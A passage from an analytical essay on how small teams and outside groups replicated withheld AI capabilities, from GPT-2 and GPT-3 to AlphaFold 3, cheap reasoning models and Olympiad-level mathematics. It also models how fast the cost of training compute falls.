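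Other groups had the ability earlier but kept quiet about it or withheld their models. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and according to WIRED none had released the result. The Grover team revealed its model in May but kept the large versions private. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its own text generator, and the chip company NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights. The replication gap, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and when a given kind of outsider first has it, was therefore shorter for well-equipped research groups than for the public. Gokaslan and Cohen shortened the public's wait from nearly nine months to just over six.

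Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the work on GPT-2 was "very easily replicable". That was true then for people who could borrow a supercomputer, although Leahy had borrowed one and still failed. It is now true for almost anyone. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's weblog, put the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level at about $73.

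### GPT-3

OpenAI published its next text generator, GPT-3, in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an API and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence, as VentureBeat reported. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the model had only a paper describing how OpenAI had trained it.

That summer, Leahy half-jokingly suggested on a chat server that somebody build a free copy of GPT-3. The group that formed around the idea became EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership and paid nobody. Because OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training data, the group assembled about 800 gigabytes of text itself and published it at the start of 2021.

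Google again provided free chips, but the volunteers worked out that training a model of GPT-3's size on them would take more than two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, offered the use of its hardware in return for a public model that its customers could run. EleutherAI hoped to finish a full-size model as early as August 2021.

EleutherAI never released a model as large as the full GPT-3. It released models with up to 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. In February 2022, the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights. It was then the largest English language model that anyone could download, but it had only 11% as many weights as the full GPT-3.

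The immediate obstacle was hardware. In July 2021 EleutherAI wrote that its code could already handle 175 billion weights, but that a worldwide shortage of graphics chips had left it with nothing to run the code on. CoreWeave's machines were ready later that year, and training the 20-billion-weight model on them took from early November at the latest until late January, about 11 weeks. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion and trained on 400 billion, so a full copy would have needed

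(175 × 300) / (20 × 400) ≈ 6.6 times as much computing.

On the same machines, it would have taken well over a year even if nothing went wrong.

EleutherAI recalls that the run crashed more than once because the volunteers had forgotten to move files off a disk that kept filling up. Phang and colleagues write that people who were keen at the start would drift away, or deliver their part late or not at all. After February 2022 several leaders left for paid jobs, and Leahy founded a company. EleutherAI admitted that it was hard to keep unpaid volunteers when the skills they were learning could earn them six-figure salaries elsewhere. In a later statement that The Decoder quotes, the organisation said its biggest obstacle was doing advanced research on top of a full-time job.

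Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, is the most detailed account of who caught up. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier thinks lack of computing power was the main obstacle, followed by lack of skill. EleutherAI had working code but no chips in 2021, and by mid-2022 it was short of people to try again. Secrecy mattered much less. Cottier estimates that GPT-NeoX-20B took about two months longer because no suitable training code was public, and about four weeks longer for lack of ready-made training data. These are rough guesses, and his upper limit for the delay from missing code is six months.

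Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing, including experiments and failed attempts, while OpenAI spent about $49 million. Much of the saving came from better chips. Meta made the weights available on request, in practice to hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers.

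OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier had set 2% as the limit for calling two models equally good, which he concedes is somewhat arbitrary. Small differences in testing methods can easily change scores by more than that. On one multiple-choice test, EleutherAI found that scoring a model on the text of the answers instead of the letters A to D raised results about as much as increasing model size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights.

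In July 2022 the BigScience collaboration published BLOOM, a model of about the same size as GPT-3 that anyone could download. More than 1,000 researchers took part. Hugging Face organised the project, and French public agencies paid for over $3 million of computing. BLOOM wasn't meant to be an exact copy of GPT-3. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3 appeared, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no freely downloadable model that was clearly better than it.

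Leading labs moved much faster. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but did not disclose it for a year. Cottier found nine GPT-3-class models built before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights. Like General Groves on the atomic bomb, Cottier thinks rivals learned from seeing that it worked. He thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not realised how useful such a large model would be until OpenAI showed them.

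Cottier is 85% confident that no independent group, very small company or university working alone trained a model of GPT-3's class in the two years after GPT-3 came out. After BLOOM's release, he estimated that someone with a good computer science degree and a few months to learn could run it for about $240 a day. Small teams could then afford the capability because other people had published the weights, and the small teams had no control over when that happened.

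### DALL-E and Stable Diffusion

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generated images from written descriptions. OpenAI didn't release DALL-E, but it did release versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

Within a few months, hobbyists had used CLIP, which OpenAI had published, to build a substitute for DALL-E, which it had withheld. Their programs generated a picture with an existing model, used CLIP to score how well it matched the caption, adjusted the generator's input to raise the score, and repeated this hundreds of times. One picture on EleutherAI's chat server took 500 rounds and less than nine minutes. In July 2021, OpenAI published better image generators, having judged that they could produce only the kinds of object in their training set. Six days later, a member of EleutherAI had combined them with CLIP to produce pictures from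 any description. EleutherAI concedes that the results were "clearly worse" than DALL-E's, but nobody had to spend millions of dollars on pretraining.

In July 2021, Boris Dayma and a few other volunteers trained DALL-E mini, a small imitation of DALL-E, from scratch. It had about one twenty-seventh as many weights as DALL-E and took three days to train on a single Google machine. It produced recognisable scenes with smeared faces, and became very popular as a joke in summer 2022.

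OpenAI had meanwhile announced a far better model, DALL-E 2, in April 2022 and was admitting people from a waiting list. Stable Diffusion came out four and a half months later, on 22 August. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway had developed the method, and the start-up Stability AI paid for most of the computing. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, put the cost of training at $600,000, the market price of 150,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chip. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Stability AI had planned to offer the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

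Stable Diffusion used a different method from DALL-E 2. Its main network worked on a compressed form of each image, which a separate network then expanded into a full picture. This made both training and use much cheaper. Its designers also didn't have to collect the data themselves, because LAION, a non-profit run largely by volunteers, had published links to billions of captioned images. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and people quickly began using it for practical work. It is harder to say whether it matched DALL-E 2 on arbitrary descriptions, because that is largely a matter of taste. Anyone who had estimated the time between the two models from the cost of repeating OpenAI's method would have expected it to be longer.

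### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, such as DNA and drugs. The paper described the method in detail but came without the code. Scientists could use a free website, but it limited daily predictions, prohibited commercial use and didn't allow them to test new drug molecules. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs, and DeepMind wanted to protect that work. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so on 11 November, with the weights available to academics on request.

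Several groups had already released their own versions of AlphaFold 3. The Chinese technology company Baidu released its version in August. Chai Discovery, a start-up with about $30 million from investors, released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. On a standard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, the company reported a success rate of 77%, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. About a dozen researchers, most of them at MIT, released Boltz-1 on 17 November, with the training code and permission for commercial use. They reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's and estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed about four times as much computing.

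AlphaFold 3 was easier to rebuild than a general language model partly because its most important data was public. For decades biologists have deposited the molecular structures they work out in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that now holds over 200,000 of them. EleutherAI had to guess what text GPT-3 had learned from, while Chai Discovery and the MIT team could download largely the same structures that DeepMind had used. They could also check their results by comparing predictions with structures measured in a laboratory after the training data ended. A general model has to do thousands of different tasks, and most have no comparable set of correct answers. AlphaFold 3 was also much smaller than GPT-3 and cheaper to train.

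The teams rebuilding AlphaFold 3 in 2024 also had the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2. DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 and published it, with code and weights, in July 2021. Two EleutherAI volunteers started a copy in the meantime but had not finished it when DeepMind's code came out. Specialists in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington finished a rival, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, though it was less accurate. By 2024 there were also several open versions of AlphaFold 2 to start from, so anyone rebuilding AlphaFold 3 only had to work out what was new.

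### The attempts nobody hears about

People remember these cases because somebody succeeded, which makes reproduction look easier than it is. A team that runs out of money or ends up with a poor model usually has no reason to tell anyone. Leahy's failure is on record only because he had announced a success and then published the bad scores. OpenAI tried to find out in 2019 who else was rebuilding GPT-2, but *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says that the company was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Nobody can work out a success rate now, because even OpenAI couldn't count the attempts.

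Some withheld models had no close public equivalent for years. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) lists the public models larger than GPT-2, and the 8.3-billion-weight model that NVIDIA trained in August 2019 is not among them. The first good public English model of GPT-2's design and roughly the size of NVIDIA's was GPT-J, which came 22 months later. Google had released an 11-billion-weight model in late 2019, but it had a different design. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, seems to have had no public copy of comparable strength by the end of 2024. OpenAI had trained it for ten months on an enormous amount of hardware, and few people had a reason to repeat the effort after it won. The lack of a copy may therefore show only that nobody wanted one badly enough, and a capability useful for crime or profit would attract more attempts.

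Successes kept secret distort the record in the opposite direction. At least five groups had matched GPT-2 before the public got a copy, and DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. Public release dates are therefore later than the dates when the first outsiders had a capability. The error is probably smaller for small teams, because most of those in this history wanted to publish.

### Fast and slow replications

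| Withheld model | Outside model | Who built it, and with what | Gap | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 | Two graduates, about $50,000 of donated computing | 6 months | Similar benchmark scores, probably slightly weaker |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-NeoX-20B | Volunteers with donated computing | 20 months | 11% of the size, not a match |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B | Meta, core team of 11, about $6 million of computing | 23 months | About 2% lower on 14 benchmarks |
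| GPT-3 (May 2020) | BLOOM | Over 1,000 researchers, over $3 million of public funding for computing | 26 months | Same size, not an exact copy |
| DALL-E (January 2021) | DALL-E mini | A few volunteers, one machine for three days | 6 months | Much worse |
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion | University and company researchers, about $600,000 for training | 4½ months | Different design, useful for much of the same work |
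| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Chai-1 | Start-up with about $30 million | 4 months | Equal on a main benchmark |
| AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) | Boltz-1 | About a dozen researchers, mostly at MIT | 6 months | Similar reported accuracy |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 make the best comparison because OpenAI built both, they worked in much the same way, and OpenAI described both methods in papers. Training OpenGPT-2, a replication of GPT-2, cost about $50,000. The final training run of OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3, cost about $1.7 million, 34 times as much. Replicating GPT-3 also took nearly four times as long as replicating GPT-2, and would have taken even longer if chips hadn't improved in the meantime.

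Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen, and EleutherAI all used hardware that a company provided for free, so the price of computing mattered less to these small teams than whether someone else would pay it. A student can get $50,000 of computing by asking for it, as Leahy more or less did. Fewer companies will give away millions of dollars' worth, and those that might usually want something in return, so a small team's chances depend on finding a sponsor with its own reasons to want the model released.

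The fastest teams also started from something that already nearly worked. Gokaslan and Cohen had Grover, the builders of Chai-1 and Boltz-1 had AlphaFold 2, and Stability AI backed researchers who had already published their method. Each release then helped the next group. Gokaslan and Cohen published the text they had collected for OpenGPT-2, and Facebook used it to train a language model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people downloaded the dataset about 1.2 million times in February 2023. A team rebuilding a withheld model today can use all of this earlier work, so the gaps in the table probably overstate how long rebuilding the same models would take now.

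## Reasoning and mathematical abilities reproduced with existing models

Since late 2024, small teams have matched several new AI abilities by taking a model that a bigger company had already released and either fine-tuning it or adding software that checks its answers. Some equalled a frontier lab's headline score within months, at an advertised price of a few hundred dollars or less. The advertised prices leave out most of the cost, and the copies were usually weaker than the originals outside mathematics.

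### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 got 74.4% of the questions right on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, compared with 9.3% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI released only a weaker early version, o1-preview, that day. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores rose with more training and more computing time per answer, but it didn't publish the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

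Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released an open-weight rival, DeepSeek-R1. It had shown a smaller preview in November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to reason. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a more polished version using about 800,000 further training examples. DeepSeek's own models generated most of these examples, and the company denies copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

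The final model scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. The two were also level on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model did worse than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of postgraduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%), and on the Aider programming test (53.3% against 61.7%). The largest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). Guo and colleagues had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took its scores from OpenAI's reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

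DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning stage at $294,000, or 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost roughly another $6 million, so the reasoning stage made up only about 5% of the total. Neither figure includes salaries, and the $294,000 also omits the trial runs on a smaller model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to go ahead.

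DeepSeek is a well-funded developer, so R1 doesn't show that a small team could have done the same from scratch. But the two main reinforcement learning runs together took less than 12 days on 512 chips. A start-up could rent that much hardware, and DeepSeek had already published the base model.

### Sky-T1 and s1

Academic teams then produced reasoning models for much less. The first to attract wide attention came from NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its announcement, *Sky-T1*, reported a training cost of under $450.

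NovaSky fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba that had no special training in reasoning. For training examples, NovaSky collected solutions to mathematics and programming problems from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba had released in November 2024. It discarded the wrong solutions and had an OpenAI model tidy up the rest. Fine-tuning on 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight chips.

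The $450 paid only for those 19 hours. It didn't cover what Alibaba had spent on the two models that made the project possible, nor did it cover generating the examples or running the earlier experiments. In those experiments, NovaSky had tried smaller models, with modest results, and had found that adding programming examples could make the model worse at mathematics.

By NovaSky's measurements, Sky-T1 slightly beat o1-preview on AIME (43.3% against 40.0%) and MATH-500, and roughly matched it on the harder programming problems. It scored far lower on GPQA Diamond (56.8% against 75.2%). QwQ itself scored 50.0% on AIME, so a better open-weight model for mathematics was already available. Sky-T1's main contribution was a public recipe and dataset. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) overstated the result by reporting that Sky-T1 outshone "OpenAI's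 o1", when NovaSky had compared it only with o1-preview.

About three weeks later, ten researchers, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, released *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same Qwen model on just 1,000 examples from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, whose reasoning Google's API returned in full. OpenAI had hidden its own model's reasoning, but this did little to slow outsiders once two other companies were showing theirs.

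Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) put the cost at under $50, and Bailey (2025), in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI’s o1 ‘Reasoning’ Model*, quotes Niklas Muennighoff's estimate that he could rent the computing for about $20. That is a fair price for seven hours of chip time, but it leaves out the work of choosing the 1,000 training examples. To find them, the team had first put 59,029 questions to Gemini, tested two Qwen models on them and used a Claude model to mark the answers. Simpler ways of choosing 1,000 examples gave much worse results on AIME.

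The table gives the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected, in per cent. They come from different teams' tests, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Built from | Examples from | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Mostly DeepSeek's own models | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
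| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (800,000) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini (1,000) | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mostly QwQ (17,000) | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |

On AIME, s1 beat o1-preview but came nowhere near the full o1. On GPQA Diamond it trailed even the preview by almost 14 points.

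### Why so few examples were enough

Training on 1,000 examples more than doubled the model's score on a hard exam, even though only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct. The usual explanation is that the Qwen model could already do most of the mathematics, and fine-tuning mostly got it to work through problems at length and check its steps. *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 work that covers the same experiment, concludes that the ability to reason is "latent in pretrained weights". Guo and colleagues reached much the same view from experiments in which the model had no examples to copy.

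The GPQA scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size as the s1 team's on 800 times as many examples. That model scored 16 points higher on AIME but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA. GPQA questions draw on specialised scientific knowledge, which a model acquires mainly in pretraining, and a model with 32 billion weights probably holds less of it than one with 671 billion. The same reasoning would explain why even R1 was so far behind o1 on obscure facts.

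If this is right, a small team can cheaply bring out an ability that a public model almost has, but not add one that it lacks. The method also works best when a program can check the answers. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists. They also used it little for software engineering, where each check takes a long time, and R1 improved only slightly on its base model there.

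### How well the cheap results held up

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by a single question, and that lead disappears if one uses OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview, 44.6%. NovaSky and the s1 team started from the same model, but NovaSky measured it at 16.7% on AIME and the s1 team at 26.7%, a difference of three questions.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested a range of low-cost reasoning models under the same conditions. They found that a model's score on small exams like AIME could vary by 5 to 15 points depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in its output. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

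Several teams claimed to have used reinforcement learning to improve a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. When retested, most of their models showed no meaningful gain, and some of the gains on the 2024 exam did not carry over to the 2025 one. Only one project, DeepScaleR, clearly improved the model across the tests.

Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning did much better. A small version of s1.1 scored 21.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. The s1 team had trained s1.1, a later model than s1, on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only versions with 7 billion weights or fewer, so their results don't establish how good the 32-billion-weight models that made headlines were.

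In early 2025, small teams could reliably transfer ability from a stronger model but rarely went further on their own. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* made the same distinction, saying that copying from a model's outputs is cheap but advancing the state of the art probably isn't. Small teams could copy a reasoning model in weeks, but only once Alibaba, Google or DeepSeek had made one available.

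### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems and must write out full proofs.

That same month, two outside researchers said they had done as well with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest. They did no training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes software that has the model write a solution and improve it, then uses the same model to look for errors and correct them. The software accepts a proof only after the proof passes five checks. The researchers reported correct solutions to five of the six problems, and later got the same result with Grok-4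 and GPT-5. All three models failed on Problem 6. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had given Gemini 2.5 Pro only 31.6% of the marks when the model picked the best of its own 32 attempts at each problem.

There are several reasons to doubt that this matched OpenAI's result. In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang gave the model hints for two problems, telling it to use induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. Choosing an approach is a large part of what makes an Olympiad problem hard. They argued that such general hints only save computing time, and they later solved both problems without hints, with more computation, so the system could solve them without this help.

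A more serious problem is that they don't state how many times they ran the system. If one run solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs solves it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that solves a problem in only 5% of runs has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 runs. If the checking step is reliable, it will then pick out the correct proof. Five solved problems could therefore come from a strong system or from a weak one that used a lot of computing. The comparison with MathArena's 32 attempts has the same weakness, because nobody knows whether the two used similar amounts of computing.

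Huang and Yang also offer the printed proofs as their main evidence, not marks from official graders. Official grading matters less here than it would in most fields, because anyone competent can check a proof.

The best evidence for Huang and Yang's system comes from a different contest. MathArena ran their published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The contest took place after they had released the code, so they couldn't have tuned it to these problems. The system scored 94.5%, which would have put it third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. Two people with a public model therefore seem to have built something that was very good at contest mathematics in general. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was as good as OpenAI's model, because only OpenAI could give that model new problems.

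An open-weight model followed in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one of DeepSeek's existing base models to write proofs and find faults in them. The resulting model also solved five of the six IMO problems, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians working with DeepSeek marked the answers. All the problems had been public for months by then, so the model may have benefited from seeing discussions of them, though few people would expect that to explain the whole result.

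These scores also required a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. A small team could download the model for free, but each difficult problem might still require thousands of attempts.

People willing to build on a public model could thus match OpenAI's Olympiad score within days or weeks, while those who wanted their own weights had to wait about four months.

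### Repeating a discovery and being able to make one

By 2026 the labs' unreleased models were solving problems that nobody had solved before. Outsiders quickly reproduced some of these results, but that is very weak evidence that they could have found them on their own.

Mathematicians soon improved on OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but this brought them no closer to having a model that could do the same for the next conjecture. Erdős had expected the number of unit-distance pairs to grow only very slightly faster than the number of points, *n*. According to theaivaults in *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, Will Sawin showed that the model's construction gives at least *n*^1.014 pairs, and the figure later rose to *n*^1.0318.

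The same happened with matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Outside researchers have since proved the result again for themselves, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). They did so after OpenAI had shown them the answer and one way to reach it.

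Once a lab publishes a proof, everyone has the result, which isn't the case when a lab withholds a model that writes software or finds security flaws. To show that they can also find such proofs, outsiders would need to attempt a list of open problems without knowing which ones are within reach, and solve about as many as the lab's model does on a similar budget. Labs rarely publish enough about their failures to allow this comparison.

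The closest thing to an independent match is the sum-product experiment with the public model GPT-5.5 Pro, but the prompts told the model which side was true. In *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, Rybin describes getting original results from a publicly available model, but these were not the 9/4 method. There seems to be no public case of an outsider using a public model to reach either of OpenAI's two results before the company announced it.

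This is weak evidence that public models couldn't have done it, because few people may have tried, and those who failed had little reason to say so. Finding out is also getting harder, because models trained after a proof appears may have learned from it. A fair test has to use a model trained before the proof appeared, without web access.

Some results depend on both public and unreleased models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) described a project on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2, which was publicly available, proposed a formula, and an internal model then proved it. An outside physicist using GPT-5.2 might have found the formula but needed another way to prove it.

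Outsiders may also get close to a discovery without using a comparable model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that the company said the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already been working on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of their approach, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, specialists were already working on similar mathematics, so a withheld model solving the problem first doesn't show how long everyone else would have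 needed.

Small teams may not have to reproduce this ability. After publishing its attempts at a set of research problems called First Proof earlier in 2026, OpenAI said it hoped to offer the same capabilities in future public models. If it does, outsiders will be able to pay to use them, within whatever limits the company sets.

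## Estimating the cost of computing power

A small team that can't build on a released model has to train its own, and the volunteers who tried to rebuild GPT-3 mostly lacked the computing power. The price of training a model to a fixed level falls every year, so a capability that is out of reach now may be affordable later. Estimating when requires knowing the current cost and how fast it is falling. Estimates of that rate differ a lot, and past prices have fallen more slowly than a widely used estimate predicts.

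### Why the price falls and the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power for training. Hardware prices determine how many arithmetic operations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, which depends on the training methods, determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance *p* is therefore

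*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let every developer, including the richest, train a better model for the same money.

They illustrate this with three kinds of developer: a large company that wants to lead the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first, nobody can train a model with "Capability X". The large company gets there first, then the moderate one, and finally the small group. By then the large company has far better models, so the small group has reproduced the capability without getting any closer to the leader. As an invented example, suppose that Capability X costs $1 billion at first and that the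 price falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million to spend would have it after one year, a company with $10 million after two years, and a group with $100,000 after four.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders' budgets grow. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Each new capability therefore tends to start at a higher price, and small teams have to wait longer for it, although older capabilities don't become more expensive to copy.

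Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that everyone learns about better methods at the same time. That was roughly true when OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in a paper, but it disclosed almost no such details when it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. An outsider who has to wait for a method or reinvent it pays more than the lab did.

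When an ability has a ceiling, the leaders eventually lose their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. But in a contest such as attack and defence in cybersecurity, a small lead can matter a great deal. A copied capability may be much less useful to an attacker once the defenders have something better.

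The last assumption is that people can use only the models they train themselves. An estimate based on training cost therefore gives the maximum time a team would have to wait, since someone could publish a model with the needed capabilities sooner.

### How fast training gets cheaper

It is hard to measure progress in training methods because old and new models rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

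score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because the tests overlap, the calculation can compare two models that have no test in common. The researchers could then estimate how much less computing power newer models need to reach the same capability.

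By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Different versions of the calculation give fourfold to eightfold, each with a wide margin of error. The method also reduces everything a model can do to one number. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. The computing power needed for a particular withheld capability could therefore fall faster or more slowly than the average.

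Hardware adds a smaller gain. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 40% a year. That trend may not hold for someone renting chips today. Woodward and Rogoyski note that demand from AI developers has created shortages of chips and memory, which can keep prices high even as chips improve.

With these rates, one can estimate how long a price takes to fall from *P*₀ to *P*₁. If the computing needed falls by a factor *a* each year and a dollar buys *h* times as much computing each year, the time in years is

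*t* = ln(*P*₀/*P*₁) / (ln *a* + ln *h*).

A team that can spend $1 million can't afford a training run that costs $100 million today until the price falls by a factor of 100. The table shows how many years that would take.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Better methods only | With hardware value doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 8-fold | 2.2 | 1.9 |

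Uncertainty about the starting price has a fairly small effect on the wait. If the original run cost $200 million instead of $100 million, the wait at the middle rate would be about four months longer.

### Checking the estimate against past prices

If better methods cut the cost of training sixfold a year and better hardware cut it by a further 1.4 times, training would become about 8.5 times cheaper every year. That is much faster than any well-known example of falling prices.

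| Level of performance | Earlier price | Later price | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 93% accurate on a standard test | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3 | at least $4.6 million (2020) | about a tenth of that (2022) | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2 | about $50,000 (August 2019) | about $73 (January 2026) | 2.8-fold |

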